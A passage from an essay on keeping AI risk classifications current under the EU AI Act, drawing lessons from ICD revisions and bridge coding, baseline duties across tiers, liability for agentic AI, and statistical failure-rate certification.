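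The word "considers" also leaves it to the deployer to notice the change and admit that it matters. The EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2025) found through interviews that many developers and users of high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. A good template could help with assessing risks, but only legislators can change the duty's scope.

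Requiring deployers to confirm by a fixed date each year that the description is still right would be a useful backstop. They could no longer leave it unchanged simply because nobody had checked. Many would probably confirm it without checking, but a false confirmation is at least easier to punish than a failure to notice that the description is out of date.

### Small revisions and double coding

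Disease classifications partly avoid the long wait between editions by making small revisions every year. After ICD-10 was adopted, the World Health Organization made minor changes annually and larger ones every three years. For ICD-11, it plans to change the codes used for international reporting only every five years, while details can change annually. The United States updates its own clinical version every October, but a large revision can delay these small ones. It froze most updates from 2011 until 2016 so that hospitals could prepare for the move to ICD-10.

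Every revision damages the record somewhat, because a count under the new rules may not be comparable with one under the old. Statisticians repair this with bridge coding. They take one set of death certificates and code each of them twice, once under each edition. For each cause of death, they then calculate a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new edition / deaths assigned to it under the old edition

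Any ratio other than 1 comes from the change of edition, as in the studies that applied two editions of the DSM to the same patients.

The National Center for Health Statistics coded most American deaths from 1996 under both ICD-9 and ICD-10. Its preliminary ratio of ICD-10 deaths to ICD-9 deaths was 0.6982 for influenza and pneumonia. Under ICD-10, coders more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness, such as a stroke, and record that illness as the cause of death. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536, largely because ICD-10 includes deaths that ICD-9 counted as presenile dementia. The next table applies these ratios to deaths from the last year of ICD-9.

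| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1998, ICD-9 | 91,871 | 22,725 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.6982 | 1.5536 |
| Deaths in 1998, adjusted to ICD-10 | 64,144 | 35,306 |
| Deaths in 1999, ICD-10 | 63,730 | 44,536 |
| Apparent change | −31% | +96% |
| Change after adjustment | −0.6% | +26% |

In the published totals, pneumonia deaths fell by almost a third within a year, although the actual number barely changed. Deaths from Alzheimer's seemed to double. More than half of that rise came from the new codes, and the rest may reflect more cases or doctors who were more willing to record the disease on death certificates.

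Bridge coding is expensive because trained people or carefully checked software must code the same records twice. It is also slow, and the first American ratios came out in 2001, two years after the switch. Because the ratios are averages, one based on 1996 deaths may not suit a later year or a particular age group. Ratios for rare causes rest on few deaths. A ratio can also be near 1 despite a large reshuffle, if about as many deaths left the category as entered it.

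Regulators could do the same for AI. Whenever the Commission amended Annex III, the same reviewers could classify a fixed sample of, say, 300 systems under both the old list and the new one. If 30 were high-risk under the old list and 36 under the new one, the ratio would be 1.2, and a 20% rise in registrations that year would not be evidence that risky uses had spread. If each classification took two hours, the exercise would take 1,200 hours. That is feasible once a year, but not every time a developer releases a model.

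### Duties that apply in every tier

A system's tier matters less if the most important duties don't depend on it. This is partly true of American device law, where "general controls", such as the ban on misleading labels and the duty to report serious injuries, apply to all three risk classes, though some low-risk devices are exempt from particular controls. In Europe, data protection and equality law apply to the care home's applicants whatever the assistant's tier. A baseline for AI could cover a drifting system from the first day by requiring every business that uses AI for decisions about people to record those uses and answer complaints.

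The obvious objection to a baseline for all systems is that it would impose costs on the harmless products that tiers are meant to spare. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 systems, 100 are high-risk, and bringing them into compliance costs €12,000 each, or €1.2 million in total. A €500 baseline for each of the other 900 would add €450,000, mostly for products such as spam filters and menu planners.

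A cheap baseline would also barely affect gaming. If high-risk systems still cost €12,000 in total, the jump in cost at the boundary shrinks only to €11,500. Lawmakers could reduce it much more by moving expensive duties such as bias testing into the baseline, but that would mean treating every system as high-risk.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that would also affect a baseline. Regulation usually assumes that the business using a technology can foresee and control its risks. With AI agents, the developer has much of the knowledge, and the agent chooses how to reach a goal. A care home can't record a use that its agent started without telling anyone. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but extend some duties to developers and the firms in between. That seems right for agents, because the developer can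 build in a log and the care home can't. However, Microsoft funded the work and sells AI tools to many businesses, so it has an obvious interest in how lawmakers divide these duties.

### A failure rate in place of a category

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose measuring how often a system fails, as aviation regulators do when they require that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs to which it applies, ε. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to its inner workings.

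The test takes an input that the system classifies correctly, for instance a photograph of a pedestrian in front of a car. It makes many slightly altered copies and records how confident the system is in the best wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed into one, the curve gives the probability that a random alteration would cause an error. The test repeats this for many photographs and averages the results. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the average from *n* inputs is likely to be from the true value:

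probability of an error of at least *t* ≤ 2 × e^(−2*nt*²)

Estimating the average to within one percentage point (*t* = 0.01) with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs (*n*). Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times the inputs. This method falls far short of the aviation standard.

On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the method came within one percentage point of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. Using a number would also settle many disagreements over classification and leave less room for creative descriptions of a product. If an update pushed the failure rate above δ, a new test would show it without anyone having to decide whether the modification was substantial.

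Levy and Perl admit that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, and that the assumption can fail when, for example, language models read text with typing errors. The test covers random faults but not deliberate attacks. A more basic limitation is that it starts from inputs the system already gets right, so it measures only how stable those right answers are. A braking system that never recognises wheelchair users could still score well because of its results for everyone else.

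Hiring is harder still, because there is often no right answer to compare with. Reviewers can agree that a shape in the road is a pedestrian, but two good managers may rank six nurses differently. A certificate also doesn't cover uses outside its range of inputs. This limit makes drift easier to detect in principle, since an inspector could compare the inputs in a system's logs with the certified range. But the authority would have to set a separate δ for brakes, loans and dosing advice, and someone would have to decide which of these values applies to a general assistant.

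### Remedies that conflict

The most direct trade-off is between frequent revision and stable records. An annual list catches new uses sooner, but each edition needs its own bridge to the last, and errors in the ratios compound when statisticians multiply them. After five revisions with a ratio of 1.1 each, the category is about 61% larger (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without any change in the world. If each ratio should have been 1.05, the correct figure is about 28%. The plan for ICD-11 is a sensible compromise, with a stable upper level for comparisons and faster changes underneath. Annex III could work the same way if its eight areas stayed fixed for several years while the uses within them changed annually.

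Advance approval reduces lag, but the more changes a plan permits, the less the regulator knows about the product people end up using. A narrow plan keeps the regulator informed but brings back the queue of applications. Lists of worked examples have a similar trade-off, because the precision that helps honest firms agree on classifications also shows firms trying to game the rules where the category boundaries are.

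The reforms that require suppliers to explain a lower-risk classification would probably make it harder to keep the high-risk tier small. If vendors of general assistants had to file a justification for any classification below the strictest tier, many would accept the strictest tier instead, and the authorities would receive thousands of assessments for products that people mostly use to write letters. Inspectors would then have less time for unregistered tools, such as a spreadsheet that rejects applicants.
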